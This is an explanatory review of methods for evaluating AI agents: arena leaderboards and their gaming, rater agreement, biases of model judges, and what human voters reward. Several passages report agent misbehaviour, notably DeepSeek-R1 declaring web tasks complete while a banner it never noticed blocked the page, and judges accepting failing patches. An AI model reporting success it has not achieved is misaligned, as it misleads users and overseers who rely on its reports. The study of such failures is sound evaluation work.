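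An agent that ranks last may still be useful. Li and colleagues rescaled their ratings so that the best version gets 100 and the worst gets 0. When the other versions had 200 skills available, the version that got 0 still won 19 of its 120 comparisons and tied 28.

Ratings from different dates are also hard to compare. CoArena's design sets the average of its established agents to 1000, so an unchanged agent will lose points as better ones join. A falling rating could mean the agent got worse or its competitors improved. A pass rate on a fixed set of tasks would distinguish the two.

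### Criticisms of arena rankings

Most public criticism concerns Chatbot Arena, which ranks chat models, but the same problems could affect any arena for agents. One problem is that the model on the leaderboard may not be the one people can use. In April 2025, the site said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was customised to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). The site added the public version, released more than 2,000 of the comparisons and promised to change its rules.

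Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies had tested many model versions privately and published only the score of the one they released. They counted 27 private versions from Meta leading up to Llama 4. They disclose that several of them work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

Choosing the best score from many versions of a model inflates the result, even if the versions are identical, because the highest score is probably a lucky one. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by submitting the same model twice. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models in between.

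Arena replied that the intervals for the identical models overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company can exploit noise by picking its highest score. Singh and colleagues' simulation doesn't settle how large that advantage is, because they report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

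A rough calculation supports Arena's figure for identical models. Under Kovuru and Jannu's formula, a rating based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of at least 6 points, and the best of 50 such ratings would be about 14 points too high on average. With 1,000 votes each, the best of 27 would be about 22 points too high. Adding 2,000 new votes after release would reduce that error to about 7 points.

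Fresh votes don't remove the advantage if the versions differ. Arena considers this good because it helps companies find their best model. But the leaderboard then compares one company's best of 27 attempts, as judged by Arena's voters, with another company's only attempt. Willison objected that an early reply from the site had not addressed this point, and that the policy encouraged companies to game the ranking.

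Arena's rules have since become stricter. Under its April 2026 policy, a company that wants a score published at launch must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* states that scores from anonymous tests remain preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. Companies can still test several versions, see the results privately and withdraw a model. Singh and colleagues had called for publishing every score and limiting the number of private versions, for example to three at a time. Without all the scores, a reader can't tell how many versions a company tried.

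Singh and colleagues also found that some models got far more votes than others. Models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while Reka's never exceeded 3.3%. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience. More appearances make a rating more precise and give the model's developer more user prompts to train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard uses a model judge and 500 fixed questions, so the gain might not carry over to human votes.

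Another complaint was that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, though the site listed only 47 as retired. Bradley–Terry ratings need a chain of comparisons linking every pair of models, and retiring old models can leave some pairs linked by few comparisons. Arena promised to mark retired models clearly. It has also released its ranking code, described in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, so outsiders can recompute ratings from the votes it makes public.

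Dishonest voting is a separate risk. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) describes how the site calculates all the ratings from a single pool of votes. A vote can therefore help a model that wasn't in the comparison. In the three-agent example, ten false votes for B over C would raise A's lead over C from 382 points to 432, although none of those votes involved A. Hiding the models' names makes vote rigging harder but not impossible. CoArena's design includes test comparisons with known outcomes and drops the votes of judges who fail them. That would catch careless judges, but someone who answered the test comparisons honestly and lied only about C could go undetected.

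## How far raters agree, and whether a model can replace them

Pass rates and win rates both depend on who judges the runs. If two careful people often disagree about the same run, another panel could produce a different score, and no model judge could match both people. Validating a model judge therefore requires knowing how often it agrees with people and how often people agree with each other. ToolEval's validation gives only the judge's agreement with people.

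### Agreement and chance

The agreement rate is the share of cases in which two raters give the same verdict. It can be high even when one rater can't tell good runs from bad ones. If 95% of an agent's runs are good, a judge that passes every run without reading it will agree with a careful human 95% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement rate, and p_e is the agreement rate expected if each rater gave verdicts at random but kept their own overall share of passes. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the judge that passes everything, p_o and p_e are both 0.95, so kappa is 0.

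ToolEval's ChatGPT judge agreed with people on 87.1% of pass verdicts. The three agents used in this check had an average pass rate of about 67.5% in the main results of Qin and colleagues. If the human annotators passed the same share, both raters would by chance pass 45.6% of runs (0.675²) and fail 10.6% (0.325²). Chance agreement (p_e) would then be about 0.561, and kappa would be (0.871 − 0.561) / (1 − 0.561), or about 0.71.

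Kappa doesn't show whether the judge errs more often by passing runs or by failing them. If the disagreements here split evenly between the two, the judge passed 6.45% of all runs against the humans' verdict. The humans marked only 32.5% of runs as failures, so the judge would have passed about one in five of those.

### How Qin and colleagues checked ToolEval

The check used 300 test instructions for each method. People gave pass verdicts for ChatGPT, GPT-4 and ToolLLaMA, all using tree search. For preferences, they compared only ChatGPT using tree search with ChatGPT following a single line of action. The judge agreed with their preferences 80.3% of the time. If people chose wins, ties and losses in the same proportions as in the judge's published results, chance agreement would be about 43% and kappa about 0.66.

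Both runs in each pair came from ChatGPT, so the 80.3% agreement is weak evidence of how well the judge compares models that write differently. Agreement was also lower on StableToolBench, where GPT-3.5 matched human preferences only 56% of the time.

Qin and colleagues report that agreement among the human experts in their initial investigations about which path was better was "relatively low", but they give no figure. They also don't report how many annotators they used, what instructions they gave them, or how they settled disagreements. Perhaps the final annotators followed the written criteria more closely than the experts had. Without a figure for agreement between people, it's hard to judge how good 80.3% is. It would be about as high as anyone could hope for if two people agreed on 80% of pairs, but mediocre if they agreed on 95%.

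### Second opinions in BrowserArena

BrowserArena reports how often people agreed. Anupam and colleagues recruited users through Prolific, a platform for paid studies, and asked them for tasks that required interacting with a website. One user wanted to find the last train from Cardiff Central to Barry Docks. After removing responses that were invalid or affected by outages or logging problems, they had 109 tasks from 98 users. The agents ran on five models, all now superseded: DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

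DeepSeek-R1 got the highest rating, although it was the only one of the five models that couldn't see screenshots. Each pair of models got only about 11 votes, so the ranking is very uncertain.

New participants made 165 more judgments on 25 randomly chosen tasks. They saw the same traces (the agents' recorded steps) and animated screen recordings as the original users, and could choose either agent or a tie. Two model judges did the same.

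| Comparison | All verdicts | Without ties |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of new raters with the original vote | 63.2% | 100% |
| New raters with each other | 57.6% | 83% |
| GPT-4o with the original vote, traces and recordings | 68% | Not reported |
| GPT-4o with the original vote, traces only | 79% | Not reported |
| GPT-4o with the original vote, recordings only | 48% | Not reported |
| o4-mini with the original vote, traces and recordings | 58% | Not reported |

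Anupam and colleagues conclude that people mostly agree about which agent is better but differ on how much better it must be before they stop calling it a tie. The figures fit this explanation, but leaving out ties also removes many of the closest pairs, where people would be most likely to disagree if they had to choose. Votes on those pairs would still count in an arena without a tie button, such as DSArena.

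The paper also reports a sizable gap between people and model judges, which the table doesn't really support. With ties included, GPT-4o matched the original vote slightly more often than the new human majority did. People matched it much more often when ties were excluded, but there is no equivalent figure for the models.

The sample is also too small to settle the question. With 25 tasks, the share matching the original vote should be a multiple of 4%, but 63.2%, 58% and 79% aren't. They correspond to 12, 11 and 15 out of 19, so these figures probably leave out some tasks. If so, GPT-4o's improvement from 68% to 79% when the recordings were removed is a difference of only two tasks. That is weak evidence that images hurt a judge, especially since a screenshot slightly improved Gemini 3 Flash's agreement with users on thousands of website comparisons. The result for recordings alone is still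 a useful warning, because GPT-4o's reported confidence rose while its agreement fell to 48%.

### What the step-by-step annotations exposed

A vote doesn't show what went wrong in a run, so Anupam and colleagues also asked the original users to review both agents' steps. The agents had written a goal for each step, and users marked whether the step had achieved it and, if not, explained the problem. Software then grouped the comments into recurring faults, including trouble with captchas (puzzles meant to block automated visitors) and pop-up banners.

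Anupam and colleagues studied the banners by generating 80 tasks on the BBC's website, which reliably showed a privacy notice. They had o4-mini read each trace and record whether the agent noticed a banner, whether it closed it, and whether it declared the task complete. DeepSeek-R1 never noticed a banner but declared 53.75% of the tasks complete, the highest share of the five models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet noticed the banner every time and declared only 2.5% complete.

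Anupam and colleagues describe this as DeepSeek-R1 consistently misleading users about closing pop-ups. The published figures support a narrower claim, that it reported success without mentioning an obstacle it couldn't see. Some of those reports may have been true, because the agent received a list of the page's elements as text and might have found the headlines behind the banner. The judge recorded only whether the agent claimed success, and the published results don't include a check of the answers. Even so, the annotations led to the discovery of a problem with the agent users had ranked first, which their votes had hidden.

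### Answers that people reject

People and model judges can also differ on what counts as an answer. In *ToolPlanner*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a tool-using model of the same name and hired two crowdworkers to check it. The workers saw pairs of final answers to 100 ToolBench instructions and marked which answers completed the task. Separately, ChatGPT compared each model's answers with ToolBench's reference answers to produce a win rate.

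| Agent | Completed, according to people | Pass rate | Win rate, according to ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolPlanner | 74% or 79% | 78% | 75% |
| ToolLLaMA, tree search | 61% | 53% | 69% |
| GPT-4, probably with tree search | 46.5% | 45% | 63% |

GPT-4 does much worse with human raters than its win rate suggests. Wu and colleagues explain that when GPT-4 failed to use a tool, it sometimes ended by asking the user for more parameters. People didn't count this as completing the task, but ChatGPT may have found it a reasonable reply. People and ChatGPT were also answering different questions, which could explain part of the gap. But the gap is 16.5 points for GPT-4 and only 8 for ToolLLaMA, so something about GPT-4's answers probably matters too.

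Asking for more information is right when a request leaves out something essential. But the instructions in this test were unusually detailed, and some even gave map coordinates, so I suspect that agents that asked for more had often overlooked information they already had.

The workers' own verdicts weren't perfectly stable. They passed 79% of the answers from Wu and colleagues' ToolPlanner when these were paired with GPT-4's answers, but 74% when they were paired with ToolLLaMA's, apparently on the same 100 instructions. There is no figure for how often the two workers agreed.

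Treviño and colleagues found that GPT-4o's judgements agreed with people's on 83.2% of 95 answers. With so few answers, the 95% interval runs from about 74% to 89%. GPT-4o's pass rate on those tasks was 68%, and if people passed a similar share, kappa would be about 0.61. GPT-4o also wrote all 95 answers, so the check can't show whether it favours its own answers over other models'.

### Model judges that read whole runs

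A judge can be consistent without being right. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), a model judging tau2-bench runs agreed with itself 98.2% of the time but with the benchmark's own scoring only 56.2% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A majority vote over repeated verdicts from such a judge would mostly repeat its mistakes.

Judges do much better on narrow questions. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) tests agents that take over computer tasks in which something has already gone wrong. The judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, has to decide whether the agent explicitly recognised the inherited error and quote the evidence. It agreed with people on 92.2% of 245 runs, with a kappa of 0.773, and on 90.5% of 4,390 separate scoring items.

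*Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) breaks each task into subgoals and gives the judge notes on how to grade them. In tests of a GPT-5 agent, kappa for agreement with the judge was between 0.84 and 0.92, even though the judge was an older model, GPT-4.1. These values are somewhat inflated because ambiguous cases counted as agreement.

A judge can still miss most of the faults in a run if its instructions don't cover them. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Its built-in judge scored each conversation on whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice and personalised its replies. Human reviewers found nine recurring problems in one batch, and the judge had caught two of them. In another batch of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 defects and the judge flagged none.

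The zero is weaker evidence against the judge than it seems, because the company's pass-or-fail gate responded only to crashes and fixed rules and did not use the judge's scores. The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described problems with the shopping cart or with confirming an order, and the judge filed 113 of them under brand voice because it had no better category. Adding the missing categories and connecting the scores to the gate might therefore help more than using a stronger model.

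Some problems also show up only across several messages. In one test conversation, a customer mentions a dairy allergy and then tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. The final reply may be polite and accurate, but a judge has to compare it with the cart to see whether the order is safe. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* cites a similar result from other work, in which judges found only 45% of the defects in runs with a correct final answer.

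*BabelJudge* (2026) lists three biases specific to judging trajectories. A judge may prefer a longer run even if the extra steps add nothing, overlook a call to a tool that doesn't exist, or overlook a wrong value passed to a real tool. The paper proposes damaging a copy of a correct trajectory, for example by padding it with useless steps, and checking whether the judge prefers the original. This test needs no human raters, but artificial damage may be easier to spot than an agent's natural mistakes.

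### High agreement with a systematic error

Suppose agents A and B each succeed on 60 of 100 tasks. A judge wrongly passes 20 of B's 40 failures and gets every other verdict right. It agrees with the true outcome on 180 of 200 runs (90%), with a kappa of 0.78. But it gives A a pass rate of 60% and B 80%. If it had instead passed 10 failures from each agent, both would have scored 70% and the comparison would have been correct.

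Two experts who labelled the same web-agent runs for AgentRewardBench, a benchmark for judges, agreed on 89.3% of them, also with a kappa of 0.78. Neither percentage agreement nor kappa shows whether the disagreements are harmless or reflect a bias towards one agent.

In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) looked for such a bias among 35 coding agents with the same basic harness design. Three model judges read each issue and the agent's patch, but not the trajectory, and decided whether the patch resolved the issue. Li compared their verdicts with the projects' test results on 250 SWE-bench Verified tasks.

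| Judge | Failing patches accepted, median agent | Passing patches rejected, median agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 22.2% |

Despite these error rates, the judges put the 35 agents in roughly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.79, partly because their mistakes favoured the stronger agents. On the same tasks, the judges accepted failing patches from the stronger half 21 to 26 points more often than those from the weaker half.

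That bias does more harm when two versions of an agent are close in performance. Claude Opus 4.5's pass rate was 4 points higher than Claude Opus 4's, a difference that could be chance, but the judges put the gain at 10 to 16 points. A change to the set-up of Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered its test score by 0.4 points, but two of the judges reported gains of 8.0 and 9.6 points.

Some SWE-bench tests reject valid patches. If stronger agents write more of these patches, which is possible, the judges would be right in some of the cases counted as their mistakes. Li had not yet had people review the disputed patches. But the AgentRewardBench data, which use expert labels, show a similar pattern. All 15 automatic evaluators accepted failed runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest of four agents, more often than other agents' failed runs on the same tasks, and accepted those by Llama 3.3, the weakest,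 less often.

Li found only mixed evidence that judges favour their own model family. A Claude judge was more lenient than average towards Claude's failures, but a Llama judge was harsher towards Llama's. Li also added the agent's final message to the judge's input at random, to test whether it misleads the judge, and found no increase in false acceptance. Advani had found that confident closing language swayed judges of customer-service runs. The results may differ because Li's judges could examine the patch itself.

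A judge may also disagree with the reference because the reference is wrong. On tau-bench, one of Li's judges reversed a nine-point gap between two agents because it penalised a procedural habit that the database check ignores. If the habit broke the company's policy, the judge may have been more accurate than the check. People aren't a perfect reference either. DSArena's users preferred the less accurate of two reports.

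### When a model judge is adequate

A model judge is adequate for narrow questions it can answer from the evidence it is given, provided people have checked it on similar runs. It can also roughly rank agents that differ widely in performance. It shouldn't be used alone to choose between two similar versions of an agent. In 8 of Li's 60 such comparisons, a judge found an improvement that the tests couldn't establish, and in another 3 it missed one that the tests had detected.

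*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) carefully checks its judge against three experts, who each labelled the same 100 trajectories, 20 from each of five agents, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The experts received the same instructions, completion criteria and database changes as the judge. This design can show whether the judge's errors affect some agents more than others and whether the experts agree with each other. However, it can't reveal a fault that doesn't appear in the information they all received.

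Correcting a judge's scores with its known error rates is risky because those rates can change when the agent does. Suppose a judge passes 90% of an agent's good runs, 40% of its bad ones and 70% of all runs. The true pass rate is then (0.70 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40), or 60%. Now suppose the agent's next version is no better, but its failures are more convincing and the judge passes 60% of them. The judge's overall pass rate rises to 78%, and the same correction turns that into 76%, which doubles the false gain from 8 points to 16.

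In Li's coding data, using the old version's error rates in this way raised the average error in comparisons from 3.8 points to 19.5. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) also concludes, on mathematical grounds, that one agent's error rates can't in general be applied to another. It recommends correcting a score only when the labelled runs cover the new agent's behaviour, and otherwise reporting a range. Its procedure hasn't yet been tried on real agent evaluations with live judges.

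The safer method is to get reliable labels for both versions on a random sample of tasks, then use the judge's verdicts on the remaining tasks to make the estimate more precise. On the web-agent data, with 80 labelled tasks, this narrowed the interval for the difference by about 13%, which would have taken roughly 30% more labels without the judge. On the coding data, it narrowed the interval by only 5%, the same gain as adding about 10% more labels.

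## What people reward when they compare agents' work

Two people can prefer the same agent's work for different reasons, such as its accuracy or its charts. The most detailed evidence on what people reward in agents' work comes from DSArena, where users compare two models' analyses of the users' own data. Studies of chat and search models add larger samples and some experiments, but the answers they cover are usually shorter and easier to check than an agent's report.

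### Votes and stated reasons on DSArena

Over four months, 779 users cast 2,038 blind votes on 12 models. The user chose one model in each pair and the platform chose the other, and both worked in the same harness. The average run took 12 minutes and 28.5 tool calls, and the average PDF report was 13 pages long. Checking two such reports properly is a lot of work, so users probably often voted after reading only part of them.

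Sun and colleagues ranked the models with a Bradley–Terry fit. Claude Opus 5 came first with 1,858 points and won 88.5% of its comparisons. GPT-5.6 Sol had 1,725 points and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had 1,640. The gap between the top two models has a 95% interval of 73 to 196 points, so first place is fairly secure. Gemini 3.1 Pro came last, winning 14.5% of its comparisons, but this result is harder to interpret because it ran at a low reasoning setting while the GPT-5.6 models ran at a high one.

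Users could also tag their reasons, and 1,751 votes have at least one tag. The most common tag was "More complete" (60.9% of tagged votes), followed by "More accurate" (48.5%) and "Better charts" (31.8%). Only 11.1% had the tag "Faster". Completeness often meant substantive statistical work. In a task on health spending, the winning analysis added separate models for each country to a regression that pooled them all. In a task on house prices, the winning analysis compared several predictive models and tested them on data not used to fit them.

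Which agent ranks first depends on the reason voters give for their preference. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rating among votes tagged "More accurate", while Claude Opus 5 led among votes that cited completeness or charts. These tags record voters' impressions, so a user who can't check a regression may call a report accurate because it looks careful.

### Which features went with winning

Sun and colleagues also measured nine features of each run and report, and tested whether having more of each was associated with winning. A strong model might win through better reasoning and also happen to draw more charts, so a simple count can mislead. They therefore used a regression that includes a strength for each model, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and the difference between the two analyses on each feature.

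The results are odds ratios. The odds of winning are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, and a feature's odds ratio is the factor by which those odds change when an analysis has one standard deviation more of that feature than its opponent. The ratio for duration is 1.59. If two agents are otherwise evenly matched, a one-standard-deviation advantage in duration raises the odds from 1 to 1.59, which is a 61% chance of winning. If an agent would otherwise win 80% of the time, the same advantage raises its odds from 4 to 6.36 and its chance of winning to 86%.

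| Feature | How often the analysis with more of it won | Odds ratio, feature on its own | Odds ratio, all nine features together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 69.3% | 1.83 | 1.59 |
| Figures | 57.2% | 1.51 | 1.68 |
| Tables | 68.7% | 1.68 | 1.58 |
| Generated files | 67.2% | 1.48 | 1.24 |
| Tool calls | 64.1% | 1.48 | 1.08 |
| Words | 68.3% | 1.28 | 0.81 |
| Pages | 50.4% | 1.31 | 0.73 |

The last column shows that duration, figures, tables and, more weakly, files still go with winning when the other eight features are equal. The ratios for words and pages fall below 1, but their intervals include 1, so the data don't show that users prefer shorter reports. The data do suggest that users who seemed to like longer reports were mostly responding to what else those reports contained. An analysis one standard deviation ahead on duration, figures and tables would have odds of 1.59 × 1.68 ×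 1.58, or 4.2, against an otherwise equal one, which is an 81% chance of winning.

These results don't prove that adding a chart wins votes, because the quality of a model's runs can vary from task to task. If a model's code crashes halfway, the report may have fewer figures and also worse conclusions, and the user may reject it for the conclusions. In the duration result, leaving out the slow runs that users stopped early would also make slowness look better than it is.

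### Where users and model judges disagreed

Sun and colleagues then gave 500 of the pairs to three model judges. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed with the users' votes 66.2% of the time, MiMo V2.6 Pro 66.6% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 67.2%, where guessing would give 50%. Rankings from the judges' votes had correlations of 0.46, 0.54 and 0.64 with the ranking from the users' votes on the same pairs. With only 12 models, two unrelated rankings could have a correlation of 0.46 by chance.

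Another person might not have agreed with the users more often than the judges did. In *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), three experts judged 100 comparisons of search-based answers and matched the original users' choices 68% of the time, excluding ties. DSArena has no second human vote on its pairs, so the judges' agreement with users can't be compared with another person's on the same data.

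Users chose the report with more figures 13 percentage points more often than the judges did on average. The judges more often chose the analysis with more tool calls or more generated files, and in their explanations they put more weight on validation and statistical support.

In the 37 pairs mentioned earlier, where the judges found better figures in one report and more correct work in the other, users chose the more correct report 15 times (40.5%). GPT-5.6 Luna and MiMo V2.6 Pro each chose it in 78.4% of the pairs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 67.6%. In one pair, about survival times, the user preferred the report with stronger charts, while all three judges preferred the other. Two of the judges explained that the report they chose correctly handled subjects whose outcome was still unknown and didn't treat the lack of a significant difference as proof that the groups were the same. Mistakes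 on either point can reverse a conclusion, and a user without statistical training could easily miss them.

The judges assessed correctness themselves, so their high scores partly reflect votes that matched their own assessments. The human figure is also imprecise, since its 95% interval with 37 pairs is about 26% to 57%. Users may therefore have been indifferent to correctness in these cases rather than preferring the worse report. A statistician could determine whether the judges were right by assessing the 37 pairs without seeing the votes.

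### A sample that doesn't match the full set of votes

The results from the 500 pairs also conflict with those from all 2,038 votes.

| Users chose the analysis with more… | All votes | 500 pairs | Judges' average, 500 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 50.4% | 68.9% | 57.6% |
| Figures | 57.2% | 69.7% | 56.7% |
| Generated files | 67.2% | 64.9% | 71.7% |
| Tool calls | 64.1% | 60.6% | 67.9% |
| Minutes | 69.3% | 62.6% | 68.9% |

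If the 500 pairs were a random sample, chance would typically move the share for pages by about 2.5 points, but it moved by 18.5. The two shares are consistent only if the report with more pages won just 44% or so of the remaining votes. The share for figures rose by 12.5 points, also far more than chance would explain, and the share for duration fell by almost 7 points.

Sun and colleagues don't explain how they drew the 500 pairs, so the sample may not have been random. Their appendix explains how they counted figures (each panel of a grid of diagnostic plots counts separately, for example), but it gives no separate counting rule for the sample. DSArena's reports can be slide decks as well as PDFs, so a page count could mean something different in a sample with a different mix of formats. One set of results could also contain an error.

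Users and judges can still be compared within the sample, because both voted on the same pairs. Across all the votes, however, DSArena's users chose the report with more pages about half the time, so they showed no general preference for extra pages. The judges chose the report with more pages more often than that in the sample.

### Citations as a sign of care

Between March and May 2025, Search Arena collected about 12,000 votes on pairs of answers from models that search the web. All of the models are now old. Longer answers and answers with more citations tended to win, with coefficients of 0.33 and 0.21, or odds ratios of 1.40 and 1.23. The coefficient for length was less than half as large for simple factual questions, so users seem to want detail mainly when the question calls for it.

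Miroyan and colleagues then checked whether the cited pages supported the claims they were cited for. For roughly 800 conversations, they used a language model to split each answer into claims and label each citation as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting, based on the cited page. Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29. Contradicting citations had no clear effect.

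This is probably because most users don't open the links. But the finding is a correlation, and a claim with an irrelevant link can still be true and useful. Users also cared somewhat about which sources an answer cited, and were slightly less likely to prefer answers that cited Wikipedia. Miroyan and colleagues describe a sports question where an answer citing Wikipedia lost to one citing more recent news.

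*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed two sets of votes by scientists who could look up the sources. In the larger set, with 12,249 comparisons, a one-standard-deviation increase in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 points, while a wider spread of sources raised it by 1.8. In the smaller set, with only 169 comparisons, mismatches between in-text citations and the reference list lowered the chance of winning by 10.1 points. Four model judges did not penalise these mismatches. The scientists' penalty doesn't prove that they checked whether the sources supported the claims, because a reader can spot a mismatch without opening a source.

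Length has no consistent effect either. Hou and colleagues found a strong preference for longer answers in the smaller set and none in the larger one. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026) reports a side-by-side comparison of two research agents' reports on 17 topics. Assessors strongly preferred the agent that covered fewer of the required points. Its reports averaged 805 words, compared with 951 for the other agent, were easier to read on every topic, and cost about a fifth as much to produce. Readability may explain this preference, but with so few agents and topics, other differences could too.

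People may also reward the chance to check a claim, whether or not they use it. In *Data Journalist Agent* (2026), reviewers compared an agent's data stories with human ones. The agent's version came with a panel that traced each sentence to its source. Of the reviewers who preferred the agent's version, 65% to 75% gave transparency as a reason, while 29% to 43% mentioned how well the claims matched the data. Nobody who preferred the human version gave the second reason. The groups were small, in one case 14 reviewers against 6.

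### Useful presentation or hidden errors

One reading of these results is that presentation is part of the work. A person who commissions an analysis has to understand it, and a good chart can show a pattern that is hard to see in a page of coefficients. Sun and colleagues lean toward this reading, arguing that users look for the main findings first and that figures make those findings easier to inspect. On this reading, a judge that discounts charts misses something the user needs.

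Presentation may instead win votes by hiding faults or by suggesting care that the agent didn't take. The irrelevant citations and the survival analysis both fit this reading.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 French votes from compar:IA, a chat arena run by the French government. Answers with more bold text won more often, even after adjustments for the model, length, vocabulary and other formatting. Each additional standard deviation of bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning. Adjusting the ranking for length, vocabulary and all formatting, including bold text, moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places.

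Removing the influence of these features should have brought the ranking closer to tests of ability if they only misled voters, but it did not. The ranking's correlation with a broad index of test results was 0.72 originally, 0.70 after an adjustment for formatting, and 0.64 after the full adjustment. This supports the first reading, since better models may simply write clearer answers, but the support is weak because the comparison covered only 38 models and the drop from 0.72 to 0.70 could be chance. Test results also can't show whether voters missed an error in a particular answer.

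Zilinskas and colleagues also found that bold text mattered much less after several exchanges with a model. The increase in odds was 15.8% when people voted after one exchange and 3.1% when they voted later. Perhaps people rely on formatting less as they get to know the content. But users choose whether to continue a conversation, so those who do may differ from the rest.

An accidental experiment on the same site gives much better evidence about cause. To save money, compar:IA began answering some repeated prompts in March 2026 with a stored answer from the same model. The site chose at random whether to show a stored answer, which typically filled the screen in 0.3 seconds, or a new one, which appeared gradually as the model wrote it. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found that a stored answer was 25.8 percentage points less likely to win a vote that picked a winner. The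 265 texts that received such votes in both forms won 57% of the time when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared at once.

Voters also gave different reasons when a text appeared at once. They were 23 points less likely to call it complete and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect, although the words were identical. Voters may sincerely cite content when something else influenced them, which is a reason to be cautious about the tags on DSArena, where completeness and accuracy were chosen most often. The effect may be smaller for agents' reports, since many of compar:IA's repeated prompts were short questions, such as what the capital of France is.

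People may have preferred the gradual text because it seemed to involve more effort, or because it was easier to follow. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 240 people in which the same model waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before it started to answer. People who waited 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful and less useful than people who waited longer did, and many participants took a delay as a sign that the model was thinking.

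The same impression probably doesn't explain by itself why slower agents win on DSArena. Among answers that appeared gradually, Chen and colleagues found no detectable benefit from a longer wait, and their data rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 points for each doubling of the wait. The comparison is loose because DSArena's runs last minutes rather than seconds, but it suggests that duration mostly reflects extra work by the agent that the other eight features don't capture.

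An experiment to separate the two readings would have to vary presentation and correctness independently. A researcher could take a correct analysis, make a copy with a planted error, such as an effect with the wrong sign, and produce both versions with and without good charts. Users would choose between versions, answer questions about the data, and report any mistakes they noticed. If charts are useful, people who see them should answer more questions correctly and catch the planted error at least as often. If charts hide errors, people should prefer the charted version but catch the error less often. Both effects could occur in the same report, since a chart can make the main result clear while drawing attention away from a bad statistical assumption.

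A cheaper test would start from real votes and have independent experts check the reports in DSArena's 37 disputed pairs, explain any errors to the original users, and ask them to vote again. Users who switched their votes would be those who hadn't seen the error, while those who kept them valued the presentation more than the correction.

Evaluators can also try to reduce hasty voting. The protocol in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) requires annotators to read both research reports in full before comparing them. Annotators are also reminded that more length and more citations aren't automatically better, and they can skip topics outside their expertise. If votes under these rules favoured charts and citations as much as ordinary votes do, haste would be a poor explanation for the preference.

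### Standards that rise over time

People's standards can also change while an agent stays the same. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, by the same three researchers as the study of stored answers, tests this with 1,260,967 blind votes cast on Chatbot Arena from May 2023 to August 2024. Every vote was on a pair of models whose versions were fixed. The analysis only compares votes on the same pair at different dates, so the arrival of better models can't affect the result directly.

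For the same pair, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an overall average of 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 to compare directly, and the share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Harder questions don't seem to be the cause, since the share still rose by 1.30 points a month for easy, single-question prompts in English. Changes to the website don't explain the rise either.

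The voters themselves became harsher. Among people who voted over at least a month, identified by their network address, the share rose by 1.90 points a month. People who began voting later also started out harsher. Voters may have expected more because they had used better models elsewhere, or they may have looked more closely and found more faults. The data can't separate these explanations.

In 2024, the stronger of the two models showed no trend in its share of the votes that picked a winner, while "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month. So judgments of which answer is better stay comparable over time much longer than judgments of whether an answer is good enough.

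These votes are on chat answers and end in August 2024, so the rate may be quite different for agents today. But the same thing could easily happen to any score that depends on people's idea of acceptable work, including a pass rate from human graders. If 80% of an agent's runs satisfied reviewers last year and 70% do now, the reviewers' standards may have risen while the agent stayed the same.

Ratings can also drift if an arena counts "both are bad" votes as ties. Suppose one agent wins two-thirds of the votes that pick a winner. If 20% of all votes are ties or "both are bad", it leads by 95 rating points. If that share rises to 40%, the lead falls to 70, even though the agent still wins two-thirds of the votes that pick a winner.

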